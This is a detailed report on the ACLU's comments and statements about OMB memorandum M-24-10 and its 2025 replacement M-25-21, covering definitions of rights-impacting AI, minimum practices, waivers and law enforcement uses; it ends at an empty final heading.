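# The ACLU's position on OMB memorandum M-24-10, the 2024 rules for federal agencies' use of AI

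## What M-24-10 was and when the ACLU spoke about it

M-24-10 governed US federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence from 28 March 2024 to 3 April 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which wrote it, is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues binding management rules to federal agencies. Under M-24-10, an agency that wanted to use AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety had to assess, test and monitor the system, or stop using it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights, filed comments on the draft, responded to the final text on the day OMB released it, and returned to the subject in 2025 when the Trump administration began revising the rules. The ACLU supported most of the safeguards. It objected mainly to the waivers that agencies could grant themselves, the discretion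 agencies had in deciding what the rules covered, and the exclusion of national security systems.

### Legal force

An OMB memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the others. Agencies must follow it because OMB has authority from Congress and the president, but citizens cannot enforce it in court as they can some statutes. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued M-24-10 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). A footnote states that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public.

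A person whose benefits an agency cut using an untested algorithm therefore had no claim under M-24-10 itself, but could still sue under the Due Process Clause, a civil rights statute or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. OMB left all of these in place. Its published reply to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), describes the memorandum's requirements as a supplement to existing legal duties.

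OMB and the agencies' own officials were responsible for enforcing the memorandum. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, noting that neither the statutes nor the executive orders specify such penalties. Because there was no right to sue and no fixed penalty, reporting and publication were the main outside checks on an agency, which helps explain why the ACLU wrote so much about them in its comments.

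One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency stop using an AI system. In reply, OMB cited the two statutes behind M-24-10. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to issue a memorandum to agency heads on the use of AI and to update it periodically, and it requires agencies to publish compliance plans. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. It also directs OMB to develop initial means of addressing "any other issue or concern" that its director finds relevant to appropriate use and the protection of privacy and government data. OMB added that it has long had the power to set binding policy on information technology across the government, and that the two newer laws complement it.

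The third source of authority was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required agencies to designate Chief AI Officers and directed OMB to write the guidance, but it excluded AI in national security systems from that guidance.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, at the start of his second term. He could do this without Congress because the order was not a statute. The revocation nullified the order but did not address what agencies had done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, so M-24-10 remained in effect until OMB replaced it.

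### The working parts

M-24-10 applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including the departments, the military departments and government corporations. It also covered the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out. Its definition of an agency excluded the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission and contractor-run government laboratories. Some requirements applied only to the large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, and the Intelligence Community was exempt from several of the most important requirements.

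M-24-10 covered AI that an agency built, bought or had someone else run for it. It took its definition of AI from a defense statute, as the AI in Government Act requires, and added notes on how to read it. Under those notes, a system that learned from data counts as AI however few parameters it has, but one that only follows rules written by people does not.

Each agency had 60 days, until late May 2024, to designate a Chief AI Officer. In large agencies this had to be a senior executive, though an existing chief information or data officer with significant AI expertise could take on the role. The officer had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use, but also manage its risks and decide on waivers from the rules, and these duties can conflict. Large agencies also had to set up an AI Governance Board under the deputy secretary, to meet at least twice a year. In the version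 of Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* that OMB put out for comment, the meetings were to be quarterly.

At least once a year, each agency had to list its uses of AI in a "use case inventory", send it to OMB and post a public version online. Starting in 2024, agencies also had to mark which uses affected rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually, but it had to publish aggregate figures. The Intelligence Community was exempt from both requirements.

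Most of the remaining obligations depended on whether a system fell into one of two categories:

- Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.
- Safety-impacting AI is the parallel category for physical and similar harm. It covers systems that trigger an action directly, or whose output is a principal basis for a decision, if the result could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

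To help agencies apply these definitions, an appendix to M-24-10 lists uses of AI that OMB presumed to affect safety or rights. The two lists have fourteen entries each. The safety list includes the control of dams, electrical grids and nuclear reactors. The rights list includes facial recognition by law enforcement, tenant screening and decisions about child custody. Medical diagnosis is on both lists.

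The test for the lists was looser than the test in the definitions. The presumption applied to a listed use if the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, even if a human official made the final decision. But a Chief AI Officer could lift the presumption for a particular system through a documented determination that it did not meet the definition, for instance because its output was not a principal basis for the decision.

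An AI system in either category had to meet the minimum practices. Nine applied to both categories, including an impact assessment, a test in real-world conditions and a review by someone who had not helped develop the system. Six more applied only to rights-impacting AI, such as notifying people harmed by an AI-based decision.

By 1 December 2024, an agency had to have these practices in place for each such system or stop using it until it complied. The draft had set the deadline at 1 August, but OMB added four months after many commenters called that too aggressive. To keep using a system that still did not comply, an agency could ask OMB before 15 October 2024 for a single extension of up to one year, or its own Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the practices for that system.

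The duty to stop was in effect for only about four months before OMB rescinded the memorandum. A system with a full one-year extension would not have reached its deadline by then. The short period limits what anyone can say about whether the rule worked or whether the ACLU's fears of abuse came true.

### The ACLU's four documents and OMB's reply

OMB published the draft on 1 November 2023 and allowed about a month for responses. In the notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), the office put eight questions to the public. Among other things it asked which uses it should add to or remove from the presumed lists, whether the minimum practices set the right baseline, and what agencies should disclose in their inventories. The ACLU had views on all of these. Over the next year and a half it produced four documents on the subject:

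- On 5 December 2023, the last day for comments, the ACLU (2023) filed 26 pages that urged OMB to widen the scope of the draft, to keep or lengthen the list of uses presumed to affect rights, and to narrow agencies' discretion to avoid the rules.
- On 28 March 2024, the day M-24-10 came out, the ACLU issued a press statement that praised the broad scope and the added transparency but called the result "an important step, but only a step", because of the exceptions for national security and law enforcement and the gap for state agencies.
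- On 6 March 2025 the ACLU (2025) and twelve other organizations wrote to Russell Vought, the new director of OMB, asking him to keep the inventories and the minimum practices and arguing that federal law requires them.
- In April 2025 the ACLU responded to the replacement memorandum, M-25-21, welcoming the safeguards that had survived and criticizing the loss of express notice to people whom an AI-based decision harms.

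Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, is the contact named in the comments and in the coalition letter, and both press statements quote him.

The ACLU's December 2023 comments are the best record of its position. In them, it goes through the draft provision by provision and supports its requests with cases, such as an Idaho spreadsheet that cut people's Medicaid benefits and a Pennsylvania tool that scored families for child welfare investigations. Its press statements are a few paragraphs each and give its conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them.

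In the 2025 letter, the ACLU was no longer asking for stronger rules but trying to save the existing ones. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, directing OMB to revise M-24-10, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) records. The ACLU wrote on behalf of a coalition it led and appealed to orders Trump had signed in his first term. The letter does not repeat the earlier objections to waivers or to the national security exclusion. This does not show that the ACLU had dropped them, since listing the rules' faults could have weakened its case for keeping them.

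OMB received 208 written comments in 2023 and answered them in a 16-page document released with M-24-10. (Some plain-text copies give the number as 2082 because the marker for footnote 2 runs into it.) OMB grouped the points under 27 topics, from the scope of its own authority to the labeling of government content, and said for each what it had changed or why it had refused. The document attributes requests to "some commenters", "a few commenters" or "one commenter", and names no commenter, including the ACLU.

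This limits what the record can show about the ACLU's influence. For example, OMB reported that some commenters thought Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion over waivers. It responded by requiring the officers to certify their waivers every year and publish summaries. The ACLU had raised that concern, but so had others, and OMB did not say whose argument had persuaded it. The later deadline shows that other commenters also influenced the text, since the ACLU did not ask for more time in its comments.

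The memorandum's wording sometimes gives a stronger hint of the ACLU's influence. Under the draft, a system's technical complexity was not relevant to whether it counted as AI. The ACLU found this unclear and suggested that, if OMB meant that "no system should be considered too simple" to be covered, it should say so explicitly. Those seven words are in the final memorandum. OMB seems to have borrowed them from the ACLU, and the change mattered to the ACLU because its Idaho case centered on formulas in an ordinary spreadsheet. But OMB's reply does not mention the change, and another commenter may have proposed the same language. Matches between the ACLU's requests and the final text are therefore better evidence that the ACLU got what it wanted than that it caused the changes.

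OMB's refusals are easier to interpret because it usually gave a reason. Sometimes it cited a legal limit, as with national security systems, and sometimes a practical one, as when it called a uniform notice requirement unworkable for such varied decisions. Only Congress or the president could remove the legal limits, but OMB could have decided the practical questions differently on its own.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) rescinded and replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum is based on the same two statutes and keeps the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and a set of minimum practices, but it merges M-24-10's two categories of AI into one, "high-impact AI".

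## Safeguards for AI that affects people's rights

Rights-impacting AI had to meet all fifteen of M-24-10's minimum practices, so the definition of that term determined how many people the safeguards would protect. Besides requiring that the AI's output be a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect, Young's final text lists the interests that the decision must affect:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, including freedom of speech, voting, autonomy, and protection from discrimination, excessive punishment and unlawful surveillance
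- equal opportunities, including equitable access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment
- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them, including healthcare, financial services, public housing, social services and transportation

The draft definition was broader than the final one. It covered effects on communities as well as individuals, and its third group was not limited to government services. The ACLU had asked OMB to widen the draft definition, or at least not to narrow it.

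The list of uses that OMB presumed to affect rights grew from eleven entries in the draft to fourteen in M-24-10. M-25-21 has a single list for rights and safety, and several of the fourteen are missing from it:

| Purposes presumed to affect rights in M-24-10 | In M-25-21's list |
|---|---|
| Blocking or limiting protected speech | Kept |
| Law enforcement, including risk scores, facial recognition, license plate readers, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole | Kept, with fewer examples |
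| Immigration, asylum and detention | Risk assessments kept |
| Identifying people in public places by matching their faces or other biometrics against many records | Kept |
| Detecting emotions, thoughts, impairment or deception | Dropped |
| Copying a person's likeness or voice without consent | Dropped |
| Education, including admissions, discipline and monitoring of students | Dropped |
| Housing, including tenant screening, home valuation and mortgages | Public housing and federal loans only |
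| Employment, including hiring, pay, discipline and workplace surveillance | Federal employment only |
| Medical diagnosis, treatment and health insurance | Kept |
| Credit, loans, insurance and financial audits | Federal loans only |
| Government benefits and services, including fraud detection | Kept |
| Official translation and interpretation | Kept |
| Adoption, child custody, and protective action for children, older people and disabled people | Dropped |

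The ACLU defended the presumptions because they required the safeguards unless an agency showed that its system did not affect rights. If an agency applied the definition wrongly, the people its system scored or screened would lose the safeguards. The ACLU called the listed uses "too important and too fundamental" to leave to agencies' discretion in the first instance.

Other commenters wanted narrower rules, and OMB reported that some thought parts of the definitions were broad enough to cover innocuous uses. One possible example was virtual reality training for workers, which the draft listed alongside hiring and firing. OMB removed that item and some others and added new ones, favoring uses that a federal agency was likely to undertake and that were concrete enough for risk-reduction measures to work. It rejected proposals for an exhaustive list of consequential decisions and for tiers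 of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, reasoning that no list could cover everything the government does and that risk depends heavily on context.

An agency could rebut the presumption that a listed use affected people's rights by documenting a risk assessment, which weakens the complaint that the list was too broad. An unnecessary entry created some extra work for the agency, which is less serious than the risk that a person would lose the safeguards because a use was missing from the list.

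### Spreadsheets and point scores

The ACLU also worried that agencies would call only advanced systems "AI" while using much simpler ones to make decisions about people.

Idaho used an algorithmic system to set benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The system cut some people's benefits by as much as 30 percent (elsewhere in its comments the ACLU says more than 30), and the state did not explain why. The state and its vendor claimed that the system's workings were a trade secret. After the ACLU of Idaho won in court, it learned that the system was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet that calculated benefits in hidden cells. Ritchie Eppink, a litigator for the Idaho affiliate, told a Senate committee in 2023 that staff had "just brainstormed" the underlying models and had never validated or audited them.

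PATTERN is a risk score that the Justice Department developed for people in federal prison. It informs decisions about their programs and release. Staff can calculate a score on paper by adding whole numbers for roughly a dozen facts about the person, but the developers used machine learning to build the tool.

OMB accepted the ACLU's point that no system is too simple to count as AI. But it kept a sentence excluding systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which the ACLU had asked OMB to delete if that sentence excluded tools like these. OMB also did not add the ACLU's requested statement that the definition covers systems derived from statistical modeling.

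PATTERN probably qualifies as AI under the final text, because its points come from a model fitted to data, and predicting recidivism is on the list of uses presumed to affect rights. Idaho's spreadsheet might not qualify, because if staff simply made up the formulas, then people defined all of its rules. M-24-10 did not govern state programs, but a federal agency could have run a similar spreadsheet, with equally serious results, and argued that the memorandum did not apply.

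Some commenters suggested adding automated decision-making systems to the definition. OMB refused because such systems do not always rely on AI. M-24-10 therefore excluded automated decision systems that did not use AI, no matter how much harm they could do.

### From "influence" to "principal basis"

AI often advises an official who then makes the decision. The ACLU wanted the safeguards to apply then too, and praised the draft for covering AI that only influenced an outcome. Its example was a model that colleges use to give each student a "risk score" for academic success. Journalists found that the scores correlated with race, and that some versions used race directly as a predictor. Academic advisers still make their own recommendations, but a score can shape their view of a student's prospects in a subject before they meet the student.

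In the draft that the White House published in November 2023, AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a basis" for a decision with significant effects. OMB changed the wording in three places:

- In section 6, which contains the definitions, "a basis" became "a principal basis".
- In section 5(b), OMB added an instruction that agencies must look to whether the particular output serves as a principal basis.
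- In Appendix I, which contains the presumed uses, "control or meaningfully influence" became "control or significantly influence".

This substantially narrowed coverage of uses that were not on the list, because a score that an official weighs along with several other factors could be a basis for the decision without being a principal one. The immediate effect on listed uses was smaller, since significant influence still triggered the presumption, but the stricter test decided whether an agency could rebut that presumption.

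For example, OMB would have presumed a federal agency's version of the student risk score to be rights-impacting, because projecting students' progress was on the list. The agency could then have argued that the adviser's own judgment was the principal basis for the advice. M-24-10 does not define "principal", although the phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one. The final text still describes risk as arising even when AI "merely informs" a decision, but that description did not determine which systems had to meet the minimum practices.

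OMB's reply to the comments mentions only that the office adjusted certain language to clarify the scope of the two categories, and does not discuss the new test. The ACLU had asked OMB to keep the draft's approach, but its March 2024 press statement does not mention the change either.

### Testing, review and the duty to stop

The ACLU had fewer complaints about the minimum practices themselves. It particularly valued the ones that could end with the agency abandoning a system:

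- In an impact assessment, the agency had to document the AI's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it was not supposed to use the AI.
- The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. OMB strengthened this practice by deleting the words "to the extent practicable" from the draft's call for agencies to show that the AI would deliver its benefits with its risks under control.
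- The independent reviewer had to examine both the assessment and the test results.
- Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it continuously and repeat the human review and testing at least once a year. If the risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable.

To show why such testing matters, the ACLU described a lending model designed as an alternative to traditional credit scores. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found that the model led to higher interest rates and fees for borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. The model put these borrowers at a disadvantage by grouping colleges by the average test scores of their incoming students, even though it did not rely on the identity of the college.

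For rights-impacting AI, M-24-10 required agencies to assess whether the model could use other attributes as proxies for a protected characteristic such as race. Agencies also had to test for significant disparities between demographic groups, and to stop using the AI in decisions if they could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination.

The example also points to a weakness in M-24-10's review, which was independent of the developers but not of the agency. An outside group found the disparity in the lending model, and an outside law firm then monitored the lender. Under M-24-10, the reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer, the agency's oversight board or its own testing office. The ACLU asked OMB to make agencies publish their documentation, which would have let outsiders check it. OMB declined requests of this kind, citing existing limits on releasing classified, personal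 and law enforcement information.

The ACLU also wanted agencies to listen to the people who operate a system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare tool scored families by the likelihood that the county would remove a child within two years, as a proxy for abuse or neglect. Call screeners who used the tool objected because, in their experience, children often entered foster care without any concern about abuse, while others with legitimate grounds for concern might never enter it. Under M-24-10, agencies were to consider operators' feedback in testing.

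Agencies also had to consult communities affected by rights-impacting AI. The ACLU feared this would become a formality, and cited a 2019 paper on workshops about a child welfare tool. Only 18 of the 95 participants came from families the authorities had investigated, while the rest worked for or with the child welfare agency. The ACLU asked OMB to make agencies disclose the feedback they received and how they acted on it. Under the final text, agencies had to use the feedback in their decisions but did not have to publish it.

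### Notice and explanation

The draft provided for two kinds of notice: a plain-language entry in the public inventory, and individual notice to people when AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them. The ACLU made five requests:

- Agencies should provide a short notice in plain language that states the decision, explains how the agency reached it and tells the person how to contest it. The Plain Writing Act, which the draft cited, covers only communications about benefits, taxes and legal requirements.
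- Agencies should have to explain AI-based decisions. The draft only "strongly encouraged" them to do so.
- People should have ample time to respond, with the possibility of an extension, and agencies should resolve appeals quickly.
- OMB should write existing disability access law into the memorandum and apply it to agencies' assessments of AI as well as to their notices.
- Agencies should consider people's need to know before AI is used on them, and give notice in advance, even of uses with favorable outcomes, unless they can show that this is impracticable.

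The ACLU based its argument for mandatory explanations on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the government ends their benefits. The Court wrote that the decision-maker should "state the reasons for his determination and indicate the evidence he relied on", and the ACLU argued that the same should apply to decisions by AI. The ACLU also argued for advance notice, because if a job applicant with a disability learns only after a rejection that software screened the application, it is too late to ask for an accommodation.

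OMB replied that government decisions vary too much for a "one-size-fits-all notice requirement", and that other laws might impose stricter duties in particular cases. This is a good reason not to require identical notices, but a weaker reason to reject the ACLU's request for explanations. OMB could have required an explanation in every case and let the form vary. A footnote in M-24-10 describes such a sliding scale, with more comprehensive explanations for higher-risk decisions.

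The final memorandum gave the ACLU some of what it wanted but weakened other protections. OMB deleted "where practicable" from the duty to notify individuals, but limited that duty to adverse decisions that resulted from the use of AI. Instead of encouraging agencies to explain decisions, the final text told them to follow any existing obligations to do so. This added nothing where the Due Process Clause already required reasons and left explanations optional elsewhere.

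The ACLU got more of what it wanted on advance notice. Agencies had to give reasonable and timely notice to people who interacted with a service that relied on AI and were likely to be affected by the AI. Where feasible, the notice was supposed to come before the AI took an action that significantly affected them.

### The 2025 revision

In their March letter, the ACLU (2025) and its allies claim that federal law requires these safeguards. The claim is strong for the inventories, which the Advancing American AI Act expressly requires, but weaker for the minimum practices. For those, the letter cites a provision of the AI in Government Act that directs OMB to identify best practices for assessing and mitigating discrimination. The provision does not clearly require OMB to make those practices binding, or to make agencies stop using AI that does not follow them.

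The letter also cited Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which told agencies to seek uses of AI whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks. That is close to the test in M-24-10. The coalition cited a 2020 OMB memorandum as well, but it is a less direct precedent because it concerned the regulation of AI outside the government.

Vought's replacement memorandum, M-25-21, kept much of the structure the coalition had defended. It classifies AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to important services and opportunities, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment that includes an internal independent review, monitor the system, train its operators, ensure human oversight,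 offer appeals and accept public feedback. They must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them.

The presumption is much weaker in M-25-21. Under M-24-10, it applied to a listed use once AI significantly influenced the outcome. Now it applies only if the AI's output is already a principal basis for the decision, so the agency no longer has to show that it isn't. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact, although human oversight alone does not exempt it. M-25-21 also shortens the list, dropping four of the eight kinds of use covered by M-24-10 that the coalition's letter had named: detecting emotions, copying a person's voice or likeness, surveilling children in school and making child welfare recommendations.

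M-25-21 also dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, the right to opt out in favor of a human, and the separate requirement to test for disparities between demographic groups. In its April 2025 statement, the ACLU objected to the loss of notice but did not mention the opt-out or the shorter list. The loss of notice also undermines the appeals the ACLU welcomed, because people who do not know that AI contributed to a decision have little reason to ask for a review of its role.

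### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the new practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among those lagging. *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor and State Departments, Veterans Affairs, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that met the requirements. Other agencies had reclassified some of their uses or still had steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

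The delays at Homeland Security and Justice matter most for the ACLU's concerns, since these departments run much of the government's immigration and law enforcement AI. The reclassifications are harder to judge, because an agency may have changed a label to correct an overcautious one or to avoid the practices. FedScoop found that agencies also differed in how carefully they classified their systems and how closely they followed the practices. Some, including the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, reported no high-impact uses. These accounts rely largely on agencies' own reports and do not show whether the practices changed any decisions.

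Federal hiring shows most clearly what "principal basis" means in practice. Pre-employment screening for federal jobs is on M-25-21's list. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably does not count as high-impact. OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* quotes the footnote about AI that is not a principal basis for a decision. A tool that helps evaluate applicants could easily "meaningfully influence" who gets a job, which was the test in the draft that the ACLU had asked OMB to keep.

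In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency still needed to classify high-impact uses better and set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies 90 days to convene such a board.

Staff cuts may make human oversight harder to maintain. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that an IT official at the Agriculture Department no longer considered it workable to keep a person involved. If officials stop reviewing a system's output, that output is more likely to be a principal basis for the decision, so more of the department's AI should count as high-impact.

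## Waivers and other agency discretion

An agency that did not want to apply M-24-10's minimum practices to a system had four main ways to avoid or delay them:

- It could decide that the system was not covered AI, either because it fell outside the memorandum's definition of AI or because the agency used it only for basic research or another excluded purpose.
- If the system's purpose was on the list of uses presumed to affect rights or safety, the Chief AI Officer could issue a determination that this particular system did not.
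- The Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the practices for the system and leave the others in force.
- OMB could grant an extension of up to one year if the system could not feasibly comply by 1 December 2024.

An agency could also exempt a system from the memorandum by labeling it a national security system. For a use not on the list of those presumed to affect safety or rights, the agency did not need a formal determination. It compared the use with the memorandum's definitions and recorded the result in its inventory.

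An agency that withheld a use from the public inventory, for example as sensitive law enforcement information, still had to follow the minimum practices, but the public might not learn that the system existed.

### The grounds for a waiver

Young's final text let a Chief AI Officer waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would either "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to base this finding on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context. One waiver could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical.

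There is a good case for some waivers. Suppose a government hospital uses software to flag possible tumors on scans, and the independent evaluation is not finished by the deadline. Without a waiver or an extension, the hospital would have to switch the software off, and doctors might miss tumors it would have caught. Complying with a rule can also be dangerous in itself. A footnote in M-24-10 describes an automated safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, which makes it impracticable to wait for a person's approval.

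A waiver also leaves a record, and any practices the officer has not waived still apply. According to OMB, some commenters wanted to eliminate waivers entirely. That could have encouraged agencies to reclassify difficult systems instead, which would have exempted those systems from all the practices.

The ACLU objected that agencies had too much discretion over when waivers applied, though it did not ask OMB to abolish them. The draft did not define an "unacceptable" impediment or a "critical" operation, and it left the judgment to the agency that wanted to use the system. Agencies had to report waivers and determinations to OMB, but they did not have to report several earlier decisions that could make a waiver unnecessary: that a system was not covered AI, that it was a national security system, or that information about it was too sensitive to publish. The ACLU considered the decision about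 whether a system was covered AI especially important because every other obligation depended on it.

### What OMB changed

The ACLU proposed five remedies, and OMB adopted only part of them:

- Definitions and examples of the two grounds. OMB added neither. At least one large agency did not fill the gap itself: GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) states that the General Services Administration had not developed distinct criteria for waivers.
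- A statement that the ordinary administrative burden of discontinuing a harmful system does not justify a waiver. OMB did not add one. For the right to opt out of AI in favor of a human, it added further grounds for a waiver, including "undue hardship on the agency".
- Reports to OMB on the decisions that the draft left unreported, with the scope, justification and evidence for each. OMB did not require reports on decisions that a system was not covered AI. The ACLU had conceded that reporting all of these could overburden agencies, and suggested that OMB's inventory instructions specify which ones to report.
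- Review by the agency's AI oversight board, its civil rights officials or OMB. The Chief AI Officer had to coordinate with "other relevant officials", but the memorandum did not require their approval or OMB's.
- Time limits on decisions that exempt a system. OMB set no expiry date for waivers or determinations, but required agencies to certify each year that they were still valid. It also dropped a sentence in the White House draft under which waivers lasted "for the duration of the AI's use".

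The draft already required agencies to report waivers and determinations to OMB within 30 days. The main gain in the final text was that agencies also had to publish a summary of each one, with its justification, as far as law and government policy allowed.

These changes made a bad waiver easier to discover but did little to make it harder to grant. Without a definition of "unacceptable impediment", critics who read a summary would have had no clear standard to hold the agency to. The yearly certification also left the agency reviewing its own decision.

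In its March 2024 statement, the ACLU welcomed the added transparency but concluded that "exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement" significantly undercut the protections. That wording is slightly misleading, because M-24-10's waiver power was general rather than specific to law enforcement. The ACLU was concerned about how police and immigration agencies would use it.

### Law enforcement and immigration

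The ACLU worried most about these agencies because their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty, and because some of them had already adopted powerful tools without basic safeguards. Its best evidence was a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. All seven had initially used facial recognition services without requiring staff to be trained in the technology, and four had no civil rights and civil liberties policies specific to it.

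The ACLU also cited at least six known cases in which police had wrongfully arrested Black people after relying on false matches. These cases illustrate the harm, but the GAO finding is better evidence about waivers because it concerns how federal agencies behaved when they could largely choose their own safeguards.

The ACLU's immigration example was a risk-scoring tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. According to research the ACLU cited, the tool was meant to steer ICE toward alternatives to detention but over time became a way to impose detention in nearly all cases. In a 2016 article, Robert Koulish found that where ICE had broad discretion, the tool rated people as high or medium flight risks 94.6 percent of the time and as high or medium public safety risks 62.1 percent of the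 time.

By these percentages, a score meant to separate risky cases from others rated almost everyone a flight risk. Proving the ratings wrong would require knowing how many people fled or committed crimes after release. If officials wrote the scoring rules themselves, ICE might also have argued that the tool was not AI under M-24-10, and so avoided the required practices without a determination or a waiver.

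The draft's allowances for secrecy also concerned the ACLU. Agencies could leave "sensitive law enforcement" information out of their inventories, and, according to a footnote, immediate notice to an affected person might be inappropriate during an active investigation. The ACLU asked for guidelines on what counted as sensitive and warned that the exceptions could make the rule ineffective.

The ACLU got some of the limits it wanted on withholding AI uses after M-24-10 came out. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to justify each withheld use and to remove only the details they could not release. Agencies could not withhold a use merely because it was not public-facing, or to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error. They also had to publish aggregate figures on withheld uses. But OMB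 did not define "sensitive", so the agencies that worried the ACLU most could still keep many details from the public.

### A facial recognition system as an example

Suppose a federal law enforcement agency had software that compared a suspect's photograph with a database and returned likely matches. M-24-10 presumed this use to be rights-impacting. The agency's options would have been as follows:

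| Route | Who decides | Who must be told | What the public sees | Effect on the practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered AI | The agency | No one outside it | Nothing | None apply |
| Determination | Chief AI Officer | OMB, within 30 days | A summary, unless the agency may withhold it | None apply |
| Waiver | Chief AI Officer | OMB, within 30 days | A summary, unless the agency may withhold it | All apply except those waived |
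| Extension | OMB | OMB, in the request | A note in the inventory, unless the agency may withhold the use | Delayed by up to one year |
| Withholding from the inventory | The agency | OMB, where the agency can share the information | Aggregate figures | All still apply |

The agency would have had trouble claiming that the software was not AI, since facial recognition models learn from data. If the agency had made that false claim anyway, no one outside it would have received a report that might expose the claim.

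A determination would have been easier to defend, because the agency could have argued that a match was only a lead and that the officers' own investigation was the principal basis for any arrest. That argument is reasonable if officers do look for independent evidence, but the wrongful arrests the ACLU cited show why a written policy is not enough to establish that they do.

To get a waiver, the agency might have argued that it could not take officers off active investigations for the required training. M-24-10 did not rule out this argument, although training was one of the safeguards GAO had found missing. The ACLU's proposed statement about administrative burden would have made the argument harder to defend.

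The extension was the only route that required approval from outside the agency. The agency had to tell OMB why it could not comply, how it was reducing the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually follow all the practices.

An agency could also waive a practice for a system that it lawfully withheld from its inventory. OMB would then know about the waiver, but the public would see only totals.

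### Waivers and determinations under M-25-21

In M-25-21, OMB kept the two grounds for a waiver and still did not define them. It also kept the yearly certification, the 30-day reports to OMB and the public summaries, and it still bars Chief AI Officers from delegating waiver decisions. The memo's section on the minimum practices has no procedure for extensions.

M-24-10 required the Chief AI Officer to make determinations personally. M-25-21 made the process easier by letting "an appropriate agency official" decide that a listed use is not high-impact and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. Under the main text of M-25-21, the officer must give these determinations to OMB only on request, but a table at the end of the memorandum requires agencies to report them directly.

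Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explains how to publish waivers but not determinations. It keeps the limits on withholding uses from the public but drops the requirement to justify each withholding. If an agency waives a practice for a withheld use, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many requirements it waived for each.

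OMB set no maximum size or length for the pilot programs that M-25-21 exempts, though the Chief AI Officer must track them centrally. Agencies should let people opt in and out where possible, and must apply the minimum practices where practicable. Agencies should list pilots in the inventory, but OMB's 2025 instructions require risk management details only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency could therefore test facial recognition on real people without telling the public which safeguards it had applied.

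Some agencies have set stricter terms for themselves. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. In its August 2026 advice on hiring, OPM offered agencies sample wording for a waiver that states its scope and duration, lists the remaining safeguards and provides for a reassessment at least once a year. These terms are similar to the time limit the ACLU wanted, but agencies can choose whether to use them.

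### How often agencies used these powers

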